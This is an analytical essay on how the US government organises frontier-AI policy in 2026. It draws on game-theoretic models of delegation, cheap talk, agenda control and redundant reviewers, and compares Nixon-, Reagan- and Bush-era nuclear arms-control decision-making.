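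Bessent's Treasury post explains why he took up the subject, because Mythos could find flaws in the software that banks depend on. *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that by September he was a candidate for White House AI czar. His Treasury post explains his preference for oversight less well. A treasury secretary also worries about growth and financial markets, and another person in the post might have opposed any new burden on a booming industry. Bessent has also clashed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip export rules (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*), although Treasury does not write those rules.

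Wiles had no department or regulatory programme to defend. A chief of staff's main institutional interest is keeping the president's confidence and protecting him from trouble. That could have led her to favour safeguards, since an AI disaster would hurt the president, or equally to defer to what Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, calls Trump's "accelerationist AI doctrine". Her own judgement seems to have mattered a good deal.

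Wiles's departure offers a rough test of whether her role in AI policy came from her office. Stephen Miller replaced her on 9 November (Whisnant 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). If the office determined the role, he should have taken over her work on AI along with the title. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months and reports a void after the staff changes, which suggests that much of the coordination depended on her personally. The comparison is imperfect because Republicans had lost control of Congress only days before the handover, and a month is too short to judge Miller.

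Sacks is the clearest case against the theory, because he no longer held government office when he helped delay an earlier version of the June order. He had argued for light regulation as Trump's White House AI adviser and continued to after he left. In September he told G20 ministers that he opposed a new regulator because "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI, Curi reported. Either conviction or his ties to Silicon Valley, where he made his career as an investor, could explain this record, and public evidence doesn't show which. Krasner pointed out in 1972 that theorists of bureaucratic politics paid little attention to links between government and outside groups, which is a serious omission when the theory is applied to AI.

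Kupor runs the federal personnel office, which gives him no obvious stake in how the government oversees frontier models, but he came to Washington from Silicon Valley. He told Curi that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete.

Institutional position better explains the rivalry between Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, because the two seem to want much the same light regulation. A source described the science office to Curi as a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory authority. At the G20 meeting in September, its director, Michael Kratsios, led the first day's programme, and Lutnick was the most prominent figure on the second. Kratsios also discussed data centres in public, although a source said officials had planned to avoid the subject. The two agencies appear to be competing for influence and coordinating poorly, both of which can happen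 even when they agree on policy.

Trump's choices support part of Krasner's argument. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that he chose Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the force and included Bessent and Vice President JD Vance. Michael is also among its leaders, so the force contains members of both camps. Trump also set its limits. Kupor said the group's orders were to avoid holding up innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe path. The officials who favoured oversight have mostly won voluntary measures, which fit within those orders. But Krasner also expected a president's appointees to share his values, and two of Trump's closest aides pressed for more oversight than his public doctrine implied.

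The choice of structure should take into account why officials hold their policy positions. If a position comes with the job, a president or Congress can change it by changing the job, although officials will bargain over the new mandate too. If the position comes from conviction or outside ties, reorganising the agencies mainly changes whether the official is heard. Michael's role on the Super Intelligence Force may soon provide evidence on this. He is wary of regulation but is now responsible for the companies' incident reports. If he begins to demand fuller reports than the companies want to give, the new responsibility has probably changed his view.

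## When central control improves decisions and when it harms them

A central decision-maker can weigh every agency's interests but depends on what the agencies choose to report, and a greater need for coordination can make those reports worse. Research described in Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) found this flaw in the usual proposal to put someone in charge of agencies that want different things. The article quotes Jim Ramstad, a member of Congress, who argued after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that the intelligence agencies needed better coordination and therefore an overall director. Congress later created the post.

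### Two agencies and a White House official

Suppose a trade agency and a defence agency each write a security rule for the same AI companies, on a scale from 0 (loose) to 10 (strict). A rule of 0 would suit the trade agency's work best, and a rule of 10 would suit the defence agency's. Each agency's loss is the square of the distance between its rule and its ideal, plus the square of the gap between the two rules, so large differences count for much more than small ones. The gap hurts both agencies because the companies have to follow both rules.

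An agency acting alone does best with a rule halfway between its own ideal and the rule it expects from the other. The only pair of rules that meets this condition for both agencies is 3.33 for trade and 6.67 for defence. Each agency then loses 11.1 for missing its ideal and another 11.1 for the gap between the two rules, so their combined loss is 44.4. They compromise, but too little, because each ignores the harm that the gap does to the other.

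A White House official who knows both agencies' ideals and wants to minimize their total loss would count that harm too, and would set the rules at 4 and 6. Each agency then loses 16 for missing its ideal and 4 for the gap between the rules, so the total falls to 40.

An official who knows only that the ideals lie somewhere between 0 and 10 would probably set both rules at 5. The rules would then match, but each agency would be 5 points from its ideal, and the total loss of 50 would be larger than if the agencies had acted alone. If the official is fully informed in some cases and knows nothing in the others, central control gives better results on average only when the official is informed in more than five of every nine cases.

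### Why advice is less reliable than it looks

Nobody in this example lies, but real agencies have reasons to exaggerate. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when they have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, including the sender's. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* that cheap talk can always be meaningless, and can convey information only if the two sides' interests partly agree.

Suppose the danger from a new model lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and only the agency knows the level. The White House wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger requires, and the agency wants one 10 points stricter. If the White House believed every report, the agency would overstate the danger by 10 points, so the White House learns to discount the reports, which gives the agency a reason to exaggerate more. In the standard model of cheap talk, which Vincent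 Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the agency can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 30. The White House then sets the rule at 65 or 15, and its average squared error is 308. If it let the agency decide, every rule would be 10 points too strict, and the average squared error would be 100.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that this pattern is general. A decision-maker should hand control to a better-informed subordinate, rather than just ask for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. This is because a modest bias harms advice more than it harms decisions. In the example, delegation is better until the agency's bias reaches about 29 points. Beyond that, the White House should choose 50 and ignore the agency, whose advice is no longer credible.

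Dessein found that a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto is usually worse off than one who delegates fully, unless their conflict of interest with the subordinate is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* reaches the opposite conclusion when a veto deters the subordinate from pursuing poor projects and such projects are common enough. White House review of agency drafts could work this way, in which case its main benefit would be to deter agencies from sending poor drafts.

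Dessein's result also depends on the decision-maker knowing which way the subordinate is biased. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) found that consultation can be better than delegation when the expert's bias is uncertain. The cases of Michael and Sacks suggest that this uncertainty is common in AI policy.

The type of decision also matters. A rule set on a scale leaves room for small distortions, but some decisions are yes or no, such as whether to let a company release a model. For yes-or-no decisions, *Accept or reject* finds that asking for advice and delegating lead to the same outcome if the decision-maker has no information of its own. A more biased adviser still gets more bad projects approved. Letting a testing office block a release, rather than only advise on it, might therefore change less than changing what the office has an incentive to find.

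A chain of command can make central control more effective. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one. If the senior official's bias is opposite to the junior's, the senior may filter the reports in a way that gives the junior less reason to distort them. The minister can then do better by keeping the decision than by delegating it.

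*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which a manager had to choose one of three projects, but only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. They wanted the same project in three situations and opposite ones in the fourth. Managers could ask for a message and then decide, let the worker decide, or let the worker choose from a shorter list. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they conflicted, so their messages were more informative than the simplest theory predicts. Managers often kept the decision, but when they delegated, they offered fewer options as conflict became more likely.

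Laboratory subjects are a poor stand-in for cabinet secretaries, who have careers and budgets at stake. The shorter list is still a useful idea for government, because a president can let an agency decide within limits. In June 2026, Trump set such limits on the exceptions agency heads may grant to his memorandum.

### When agencies coordinate better without a centre

Dessein's 2002 model has one subordinate, so it cannot show what happens when two agencies' decisions have to fit together. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies that case, with losses like those in the worked example. The two divisions don't know each other's ideals and may exaggerate their own. The parameter δ sets how much the gap between the two decisions matters compared with each decision's fit to local conditions. The parameter λ is the weight each manager puts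 on their own division, with the rest going to the other, so 1/2 means equal concern for both and 1 means complete self-interest. The managers either report to a headquarters that decides for both, or exchange messages and then decide separately at the same time.

Managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because the aims of headquarters are closer to each manager's own than other managers' aims are. This gap narrows as the need for coordination grows. Headquarters then forces more of a compromise and gives less weight to local conditions, so managers exaggerate more to be heard. When managers decide for themselves, a greater need for coordination makes them pay more attention to each other to avoid a mismatch, so they gain less by exaggerating.

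As a result, the separate divisions can do better even when coordination matters a great deal. If λ is between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.61), they do better for any finite, positive need for coordination. Managers at that upper limit count the other division's losses about 65 per cent as heavily as those of their own division. The separate divisions also do better at any level of bias if δ is small enough. For larger values of δ, headquarters does better if the managers' bias exceeds a cutoff somewhere above 17/28. The two arrangements do equally well if the managers are unbiased, if coordination doesn't matter at all, or in the limit where only coordination matters.

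For the worked example's weights, with δ at 1 and completely self-interested agencies, these formulas give a loss of 0.46 under central control and 0.50 under separate control, as a share of the total variance in local conditions. A perfectly informed centre would lose 0.40. Central control therefore does slightly better here, even though the agencies mislead the centre. With δ still at 1, separate control does better once λ falls below about 0.66. If the agencies remain completely self-interested, separate control does better only when δ falls below about 0.2.

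An organisation can change this bias. Alonso and colleagues describe how General Motors left its divisions in charge of their own products in the 1920s but set up committees where the divisions' engineers could share ideas. It also began paying managers partly on the whole company's profits. Alfred Sloan, its president, thought the bonus plan had done almost as much as the committees to make the arrangement work. BP's oil exploration business later made similar changes. Managers there who got excellent results but did little to help other units could keep their jobs, though their careers usually stalled.

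Central control becomes more attractive if one agency can act first. That agency stays closer to its own ideal because it knows the other will have to adjust, and the other exaggerates its needs to try to influence the first agency's decision. In this version of the model, headquarters makes better decisions at any given level of bias once coordination is important enough, although for a given need for coordination, the agencies still do better if their bias is small enough. Commerce could act first on AI because of its export powers.

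The case for a lead agency is weaker in this model. Giving one division both decisions does worse than letting the two decide in turn, at least when the divisions are otherwise alike, which they often aren't. Deimen (2023) found that a better-informed division may deserve the authority even if it matters less to the organisation's overall results. By that reasoning, the natural leader on model security is the agency that understands the models best, even if another agency has more at stake. There is also a case for sharing some decisions. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found that letting a subordinate control one of two activities can improve communication if the activities reinforce each other, but worsens it if one substitutes for the other.

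### How the order of votes picks the winner

In a 1986 article on agenda control, the political scientist Thomas Hammond argued that procedure can determine what a government organisation decides, even if everyone is honest and well informed. Suppose three agencies have to decide whether to allow a general release of a powerful new model (option A), release it only to approved users (B), or hold it back for more tests (C).

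The trade agency prefers A, then B, then C. The intelligence agency prefers B, then C, then A. The agency that defends civilian networks prefers C, then A, then B. If the model is going to be released anyway, it would rather everyone had it, because a limited release would leave most defenders without it.

They vote on two options first, and the winner then faces the third. If A faces B first, A wins two to one and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A faces C first, C wins and then loses to B. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so any of the three can win. An official who wants the model held back can get that result by scheduling the vote between A and B first.

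Agencies can resist by voting strategically. If the trade agency sees that A will lose to C in the final round, it can vote for B in the opening round, and B then beats C. But the official who sets the schedule can anticipate this and start with B against C, which produces C when everyone votes strategically. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, earlier theory held that an agenda setter has almost dictatorial influence over sincere voters and much less over strategic ones. The article shows that this influence grows again under the more varied agendas that Congress and its committees use in practice.

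The order of voting can determine the outcome here only because the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the three agencies differed only over how strict to be, with B as the middle option, no agency would rank B last and B would beat both of the others in any order. Cycles can arise when a dispute involves several issues at once, and disputes about frontier AI often combine trade, secrecy and defence.

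NSC committees don't normally decide by majority vote, but the official who drafts the options paper has a power similar to setting the agenda for a vote, because an option that a working group drops may never reach the president. Hammond argued more broadly that a hierarchy acts as an agenda, since it determines which officials compare which options before their superiors see the result. Some presidents have tried to limit this power by having rival officials argue before them in person, which scholars call multiple advocacy.

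It may help more to have the committee discuss proposals and then let a leader decide. Dessein (2007), in *Why a Group Needs a Leader*, found that committees run this way often do better than committees that vote. The leader can still be the person who sets the agenda, so this prevents circular votes without limiting that person's influence.

### The case for overlapping agencies

Landau, a political scientist, argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that duplication, which reformers usually treat as waste, could make government more reliable. He described an airliner that landed safely despite a rudder fault because the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Airliners are reliable because they carry more parts than they strictly need. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021)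 quotes his warning that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in his book *Parallel Systems* (1985).

Suppose two reviewers make independent errors, and either can block a release. If each misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, both will miss the same one 4 per cent of the time. If each also raises a false alarm over 10 per cent of safe models, both will approve a safe model 81 per cent of the time, so they will block 19 per cent of safe models. A different rule for blocking releases would change these rates.

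| Who can block a model | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two reviewers | 4% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 36% | 1% |
| Any two of three reviewers | 10.4% | 2.8% |

The value of a second reviewer with a veto depends on how rare dangerous models are and how much harm they could do. If five models in a hundred are dangerous, the second reviewer stops 0.8 more of them on average and blocks about 8.6 more safe ones, or roughly eleven safe models for every additional dangerous one. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the danger is catastrophic, but not if it is minor. Three reviewers deciding by majority make fewer errors of both kinds than one reviewer, but the government has to pay for three reviews.

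A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers share assumptions. Suppose both rely on the same test, which misses a tenth of dangerous models, and the rest of their misses are independent. Each reviewer still misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, but together they now miss 11 per cent instead of 4. The second veto also blocks more safe models for each additional dangerous one it stops, about nineteen.

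Overlap can also change how hard the reviewers work. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticises earlier research for treating the agencies' behaviour as fixed, when they might compete or leave the work to each other. Suppose two reviewers relax because each trusts the other to catch mistakes, and each misses 45 per cent of dangers as a result. Together they miss 20 per cent, the same share that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

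### Which assumptions fit frontier AI

All the delegation models assume that the agencies know something the centre doesn't. This is true of their own needs, since the Pentagon knows better than the White House what a commander requires from an AI model. It is less true of the AI models themselves, because the labs hold most of that information and largely choose what to share. In Dessein's model, great uncertainty, such as that about frontier AI, favours delegation, but delegating to an agency that is equally uncertain gains nothing. The case for delegation therefore depends on how well the government can test AI models for itself.

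The assumption that nobody can check a message fits some disputes well. Emil Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable a model mid-operation was close to cheap talk until a judge asked for the evidence. But another team with access to the same model can check the result of a cyber test by running it again. White House staff can therefore rely more on agencies' reports of what a model does than on their predictions of what a supplier might do.

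Alonso and colleagues also assume a headquarters that wants the best overall result. They expect broadly similar findings if it favours one division, but a strong enough bias can undo the benefit of central control. In the worked example, a fully informed official who sided with the trade agency would set both rules at 0, for a total loss of 100, twice the loss from an official who knows nothing. White House staff with firm views for or against AI regulation do not closely match the model's neutral headquarters.

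The agencies are probably too biased for separate decisions always to be better. Halperin describes officials who defend their core mission and their autonomy, which does not suggest that the Pentagon gives Commerce's losses as much as 65 per cent of the weight it gives its own. Two offices in one department, such as CAISI and BIS, may come closer because they answer to the same secretary. This suggests letting offices within a department settle their own disputes and having someone above the departments settle the important disputes between them.

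In these models, an organisation can decide in advance who will make a decision but cannot commit to how that person will use the information. The NSC fits this description because a president can change its procedure at any time. Alonso and colleagues note that in models where the organisation can make such a commitment, central control always does at least as well as separate control. Fixed criteria and legal deadlines partly commit a committee in this way, which is a theoretical argument for binding the centre with rules.

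The redundancy figures need further changes before they apply to frontier AI. No American agency has a general power to block a frontier model's release, so a second reviewer now adds mostly delay and advice. It is also doubtful that reviewers would err independently, because Treasury, the NSA and CISA share a classified cyber test, and a flaw in it would mislead all three. Labs release too few frontier models for anyone to measure error rates as low as 4 per cent.

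Most of these models also leave out time. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished the right to decide from actual control over decisions, and argued that subordinates gain actual control when their superiors are overloaded or must act quickly. If a White House office as small as ONCD had to approve every urgent decision on AI, it would often end up signing what an agency had drafted.

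## How the White House framed the choices in nuclear arms control

In early 1968 Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposed banning biological weapons and asked Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara for his department's view. McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who asked the Army, which asked the people who ran its biological programme. They replied that they could not accept any limits. The Army's chief of staff had no reason to oppose his own people, the chiefs did not attack each other's programmes, and neither secretary was willing to ask President Johnson to overrule the military.

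In 1969 Richard Nixon's White House put the question differently, asking the agencies for a paper that gave the arguments for and against several options, including giving up the weapons altogether, but recommended none. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs now had to defend his position in front of a president he saw almost every week. He conceded that the military could do without the weapons, and Nixon gave them up. This account comes from Morton Halperin, who worked on the question in both administrations and called it his own version of events. He gave it at a round table of former officials, recorded in Daalder and Destler's *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (2001). Although the new president may have mattered as much as the new memo, the comparison is useful because the US government seldom decides the same question under two procedures.

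Nuclear arms control allows a longer comparison, because three administrations negotiated over much the same arsenals but organized their policymaking differently. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed out that no department had clear authority over arms control policy, so each president decided how to make it.

### The Verification Panel

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The Soviet Union was quickly adding large land-based missiles. The United States had stopped adding missiles but planned to fit many of them with MIRVs, multiple warheads that could each hit a separate target. Both countries were also working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to shoot down incoming warheads.

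ACDA, the separate arms control agency, ran the interagency work at first. Spurgeon Keeny, one of its assistant directors, recalled that setting deadlines for the Joint Chiefs had little effect. He came to think the talks would not progress until the president made them his own, and he welcomed the NSC staff's takeover. Gerard Smith, his boss and the chief negotiator, resented it.

The White House set up the Verification Panel in July 1969 to study whether the United States could check Soviet compliance with an agreement. The panel soon took over every technical question in the talks. It had the same members as an existing committee of undersecretaries, according to Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official on the delegation. But Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, chaired the panel, while the undersecretary of state chaired the committee. CIA's *Verification Panel Meeting*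 (1970) lists the attorney general and a presidential science official at one session, alongside people from State and ACDA.

A question went first to the panel's working group, chaired by a member of Kissinger's staff, where officials from State, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs and the CIA analysed it and drafted options. Kissinger's panel debated the options, the NSC discussed them with Nixon, and the staff wrote up his decision as instructions for the negotiators. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the declassified SALT records counts nearly fifty panel meetings and seventeen sets of instructions by October 1972. A separate committee under ACDA's deputy director answered the delegation's routine questions.

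Philip Odeen, who chaired the working group from late 1971, thought it did serious work, but said that many of the NSC's other groups existed mainly "to keep the bureaucracy busy". An agency could no longer just object, because its preference appeared in a paper next to everyone else's, and other agencies could test the claims behind it. The theory of cheap talk assumes that nobody can check a report, but the panel let Kissinger check what agencies told him.

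Kissinger also consulted four outside scientists. At one point the American position was stuck at four ABM sites, and he hesitated to go lower. Barry Carter, the aide who briefed the scientists, recalled them explaining that four sites were worth little because Soviet missiles would soon exhaust and overwhelm them. The final treaty allowed each country two sites.

### Two negotiations at once

The most important bargaining took place outside this system. In January 1971 Kissinger told his aide William Hyland that he would try to negotiate a SALT breakthrough himself, according to Hyland's memoirs, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*. On 9 January he went to the Soviet embassy and told Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin that the United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union started no new land-based missiles and kept talking about offensive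 weapons.

In *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan use Nixon's secret tapes to explain why he and Kissinger hid Kissinger's negotiations with Dobrynin from Smith and the secretaries of state and defense. They feared leaks and believed that officials who favoured compromise would produce an agreement that endangered the country. Nixon also distrusted Smith and wanted the credit for himself. Kissinger recalled in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that his contacts with Dobrynin grew into almost daily exchanges. Barry Carter said Kissinger was not a detailed, technical person, but the agencies' experts could not check his offers because they did not know he was negotiating.

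By May the two negotiations were interfering with each other. Smith's Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, talked to him for five hours on a boat and outlined terms close to Kissinger's secret offer. Kissinger complained to Dobrynin by telephone on 11 May, according to a transcript in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. He had to tell Smith how to answer Semenov but could not tell him the idea had come from the White House. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to offer anything, and that the Soviet delegation knew nothing of the private channel either. Kissinger warned that a formal American answer in Vienna would bring "total confusion".

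On 20 May Nixon announced that the two governments would work out an ABM agreement and, "together with" it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Smith had learned of the deal the day before. He wrote in his memoirs that he pointed out several gaps, including the lack of a freeze on building submarine missiles. The announcement did not make clear whether the offensive talks would run alongside the ABM talks or after them, or whether the limits would cover submarines, so the negotiators needed almost another year.

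Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences indefinitely, and the interim agreement froze certain offensive forces for five years. Nixon and Kissinger maintained that the normal process could never have produced them. Their claim is plausible, since the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs had little enthusiasm for the talks. But Smith thought the Soviet concession of 1971 was smaller than Kissinger claimed. Semenov's remarks on the boat also suggest that the formal talks might have reached the same terms, unless he was passing on what Moscow had heard from Kissinger.

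### The submarine muddle

By the time of the Moscow summit, both sides accepted that the Soviet Union could have up to 62 modern missile submarines carrying 950 missiles. They disagreed about how many it could build before it had to scrap anything.

Kissinger explained his arithmetic in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations* from the summit. The United States believed that the Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern submarines. Replacing its old G-class and H-class boats would bring the total to 48, and replacing old land-based missiles would bring it to 62. Soviet officials treated 48 as the number of modern submarines they already had. That would let them add five to seven new boats, with 16 missiles each, before retiring any old weapons. Kissinger said the Senate would never approve such terms.

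In *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1972), Kissinger told Smith on 21 May that the starting point should be about 41 to 43 boats. But the Soviet negotiator Leonid Smirnov later said he had received word in March that Nixon accepted 48 without the old boats. Kissinger replied that he had always counted the old boats in the 48, but Dobrynin said Kissinger had not done so with him.

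By late evening on 25 May, the gap was down to about 70 missiles on old diesel submarines. Kissinger proposed ignoring them unless the Soviet navy fitted those boats with modern missiles. The signed protocol kept the ceilings of 62 submarines and 950 missiles and required the Soviet Union to retire an older missile for each one it added above 740.

Nixon had left the delegation in Helsinki while he and Kissinger bargained in Moscow. Smith sent advice on the submarine formula and said it was the best he could suggest "in view of short time". Odeen, in Washington, had to get answers from the agencies within two to four hours, and on one of those days nobody could find the CIA director, who had apparently gone shopping.

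The delegation did catch a worse mistake. Garthoff recalled that Kissinger's party had tentatively agreed to wording on the size of missile silos that would have accidentally stopped the United States from installing its own MIRVs, and that the negotiators in Helsinki warned Kissinger. The Moscow record, which probably concerns the same wording, shows that Kissinger accepted a sentence saying silos "will not be increased" in size, then refused Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko's offer to loosen it in America's favour.

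### Which failures the structure caused

The structure caused much of the muddle over submarines. One official had discussed the numbers privately over many months, no other agency had a full record of what he had said, and the people who knew submarines best saw the terms late. Haste made matters worse, but the White House had itself chosen the summit date and the arrangement that left the experts in another city. Smith identified the gap in May 1971, so someone in the government knew about it before the announcement.

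The failure to limit multiple warheads (MIRVs) has a different explanation. Some officials and outside experts had pressed for a ban on testing and deploying them, but Nixon and Kissinger rejected one before the private channel took up SALT. David Aaron, who served on the delegation, remembered a bitter fight over MIRV testing that began under Johnson. The critics had therefore already made their case. Recent scholarship described by Cameron (2025) argues that Washington meant to limit Soviet advantages in numbers without limiting its own lead in high technology. If so, this part of the policy was coherent, however unwise it looked once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. A better committee might have made Nixon consider that risk for longer, but no evidence suggests that he would have decided differently.

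Secret diplomacy can include the experts. Under Jimmy Carter, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance also ran a private channel through Dobrynin and allowed only two copies of the written exchanges in his department. But he consulted the defense secretary and the national security adviser at a weekly lunch. The negotiator, Paul Warnke, knew about the channel and turned its results into treaty text. State Department experts could discuss the issues but could not take the papers out of the building. Thomas McNamara, who drafted some of the American replies, thought this made the rivalry of the Kissinger years much more manageable.

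Carter's team had also shown the risk of principals making decisions without their staff. Although much of the staff was apprehensive, the principals surprised Moscow in March 1977 with a proposal for deep arms cuts, which the Soviet leaders rejected within a day or so. The two governments signed SALT II in 1979, but the Senate never ratified it.

### State against Defense

During Ronald Reagan's first term, his administration had strong advocates, but only Reagan, who disliked technical detail, had the standing to settle their disputes. They argued mainly over nuclear missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile that threatened Western Europe, and NATO planned to respond with American Pershing II and cruise missiles.

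Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, championed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. The idea came from Europe. According to Time magazine, Perle extended it to SS-20s in Asia because the Soviet military could move them west. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger took the proposal to the White House. Secretary of State Alexander Haig and his aide Richard Burt opposed it, but Reagan chose the zero option. It was very popular with the public, but Time judged that it was making no progress in the Geneva talks.

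Jonathan Howe, who ran State's political-military bureau, remembered many meetings as a battle between "the two Richards". He also said that State and the Joint Chiefs often held similar positions while Weinberger's civilian staff opposed both. This is hard to reconcile with any simple theory that officials' views follow their departments, since the Joint Chiefs and the civilian staff both worked under Weinberger.

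In July 1982 the American negotiator in Geneva, Paul Nitze, went for a walk in the woods with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky. They sketched a compromise that would reduce the SS-20s and let the United States deploy cruise missiles but no Pershing IIs. No department had approved it. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* recounts how Perle, once Nitze's protégé, opposed the plan and urged Weinberger to fight it. Reagan decided to keep the Pershings. The Kremlin also rejected the formula, probably hoping to free Europe of American missiles with fewer concessions.

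Better coordination in Washington would therefore not have produced a treaty in 1982. Preparation was still weak, because a negotiator with an unworkable opening position had to invent a fallback on his own. When he brought it home, the objections reached Reagan and he ruled on them, which had not happened with Smith's doubts in 1971. The American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

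In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating this whole class of missiles on both sides. The agreement adopted Perle's "non-negotiable" terms, although it took a new Soviet leader to accept them. This outcome also suggests that the zero option was more than a product of infighting.

George Shultz, who succeeded Haig as secretary of state in 1982, won a series of arguments in 1984 and talked the national security adviser out of appointing an arms control "czar" in the White House. Shultz called the resulting arrangement the "Nitze–Shultz–Reagan lineup", according to the chapter *The Strategic Concept* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze. State officials chaired most of the interagency groups. Before each trip to meet the Soviet foreign minister, Shultz had breakfast with Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs and promised to check with the Chiefs before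 accepting anything they were uneasy about. Allen Holmes, who chaired several of the groups, recalled that Shultz kept his word.

The timing is slight evidence that this arrangement helped, since Shultz and Gromyko agreed to restart the talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power. But Reagan had also just won re-election and wanted negotiations, so the structure may have followed from his change of mind. The new system also didn't always bind him. A very small group prepared the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where he and Gorbachev discussed far deeper nuclear cuts than the agencies expected, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs expressed his unhappiness afterwards.

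### The group that did not officially exist

George H. W. Bush moved the chair back to the NSC staff. Arnold Kanter, its senior director for defence policy and arms control, led the official interagency committee, but its meetings were too large to be useful. He soon replaced them with a smaller gathering he called the "Ungroup", because it did not officially exist.

The Ungroup brought together one senior official each from State, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA's arms control staff and ACDA. At a higher level, the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had lunch about once a week with the secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as a former participant recalls in The Steady State's *The National Security Act Of 1947*. Bush also held informal NSC meetings, known as the "Gang of Eight", which are covered in declassified records described by the Office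 of the Historian. Susan Koch, who worked on arms control at ACDA and then for the NSC, called the Ungroup a real team. She was an insider, but she also acknowledged how much the group had inherited.

Bush inherited much of the text of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) from Reagan's negotiators, who had begun talks in 1982. The treaty limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules. In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that any treaty depend on American concessions over missile defence. Bush and Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991. The Ungroup helped finish the work, but no interagency group could have finished it while the Soviet Union insisted on those concessions.

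The most dramatic cuts came two months later, outside the treaty process. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-based short-range nuclear weapons from around the world, take nuclear cruise missiles and bombs off its ships and submarines, and end the constant alert of its strategic bombers. Koch understood that the plan had come mainly from the Defense Department, where officials already wanted reductions, and that only a small group had worked on it.

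An interagency team flew to Moscow on 5 October to persuade the Soviet government to respond in kind. Gorbachev announced matching cuts on television three hours after the team landed, before it had met anyone.

This speed is weak evidence that the Ungroup was effective. Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and both presidents feared losing control of nuclear weapons scattered across a disintegrating country. Fuhrmann and Early conclude in *Following START* that a full explanation must include Bush himself and his willingness to take risks. The main lesson about structure is that Bush did not have to win over the department that would carry out his order, because the Pentagon had designed the cuts and controlled the weapons.

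### The record by goals, tools, stability and execution

| Period | Goals | Tools | Stability | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon, 1969–72 | Clear to Nixon and Kissinger, partly hidden from the cabinet | Two negotiations that sometimes conflicted | Lasting ABM Treaty; five-year limit on offensive weapons | Slow, with late repairs by people who had not seen the terms |
| Reagan, 1981–84 | State and Defense disagreed about what deal to seek | Missile deployment went ahead; talks collapsed | Zero option survived, without a treaty | Deployment on schedule; negotiator improvised |
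| Bush, 1989–92 | Largely shared | Treaty and unilateral cuts supported each other | START lasted until 2009; the unilateral cuts were not legally binding | Fast |

Soviet circumstances explain much of the difference between the rows. Brezhnev wanted an agreement in 1972 and worried about Nixon's opening to China. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, which made any negotiation difficult. Bush dealt with a Soviet government that was making concessions and then collapsing. Kanter's group would have a much less impressive record if it had faced Brezhnev.

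A fairer comparison uses factors Washington controlled, such as whether experts saw the terms in time and whether agencies knew what they had to carry out. The Verification Panel did well on those points until Kissinger stopped relying on it, and the Bush arrangement did best. Reagan's first-term arrangement did badly, mainly because it left basic disagreements unresolved for months.

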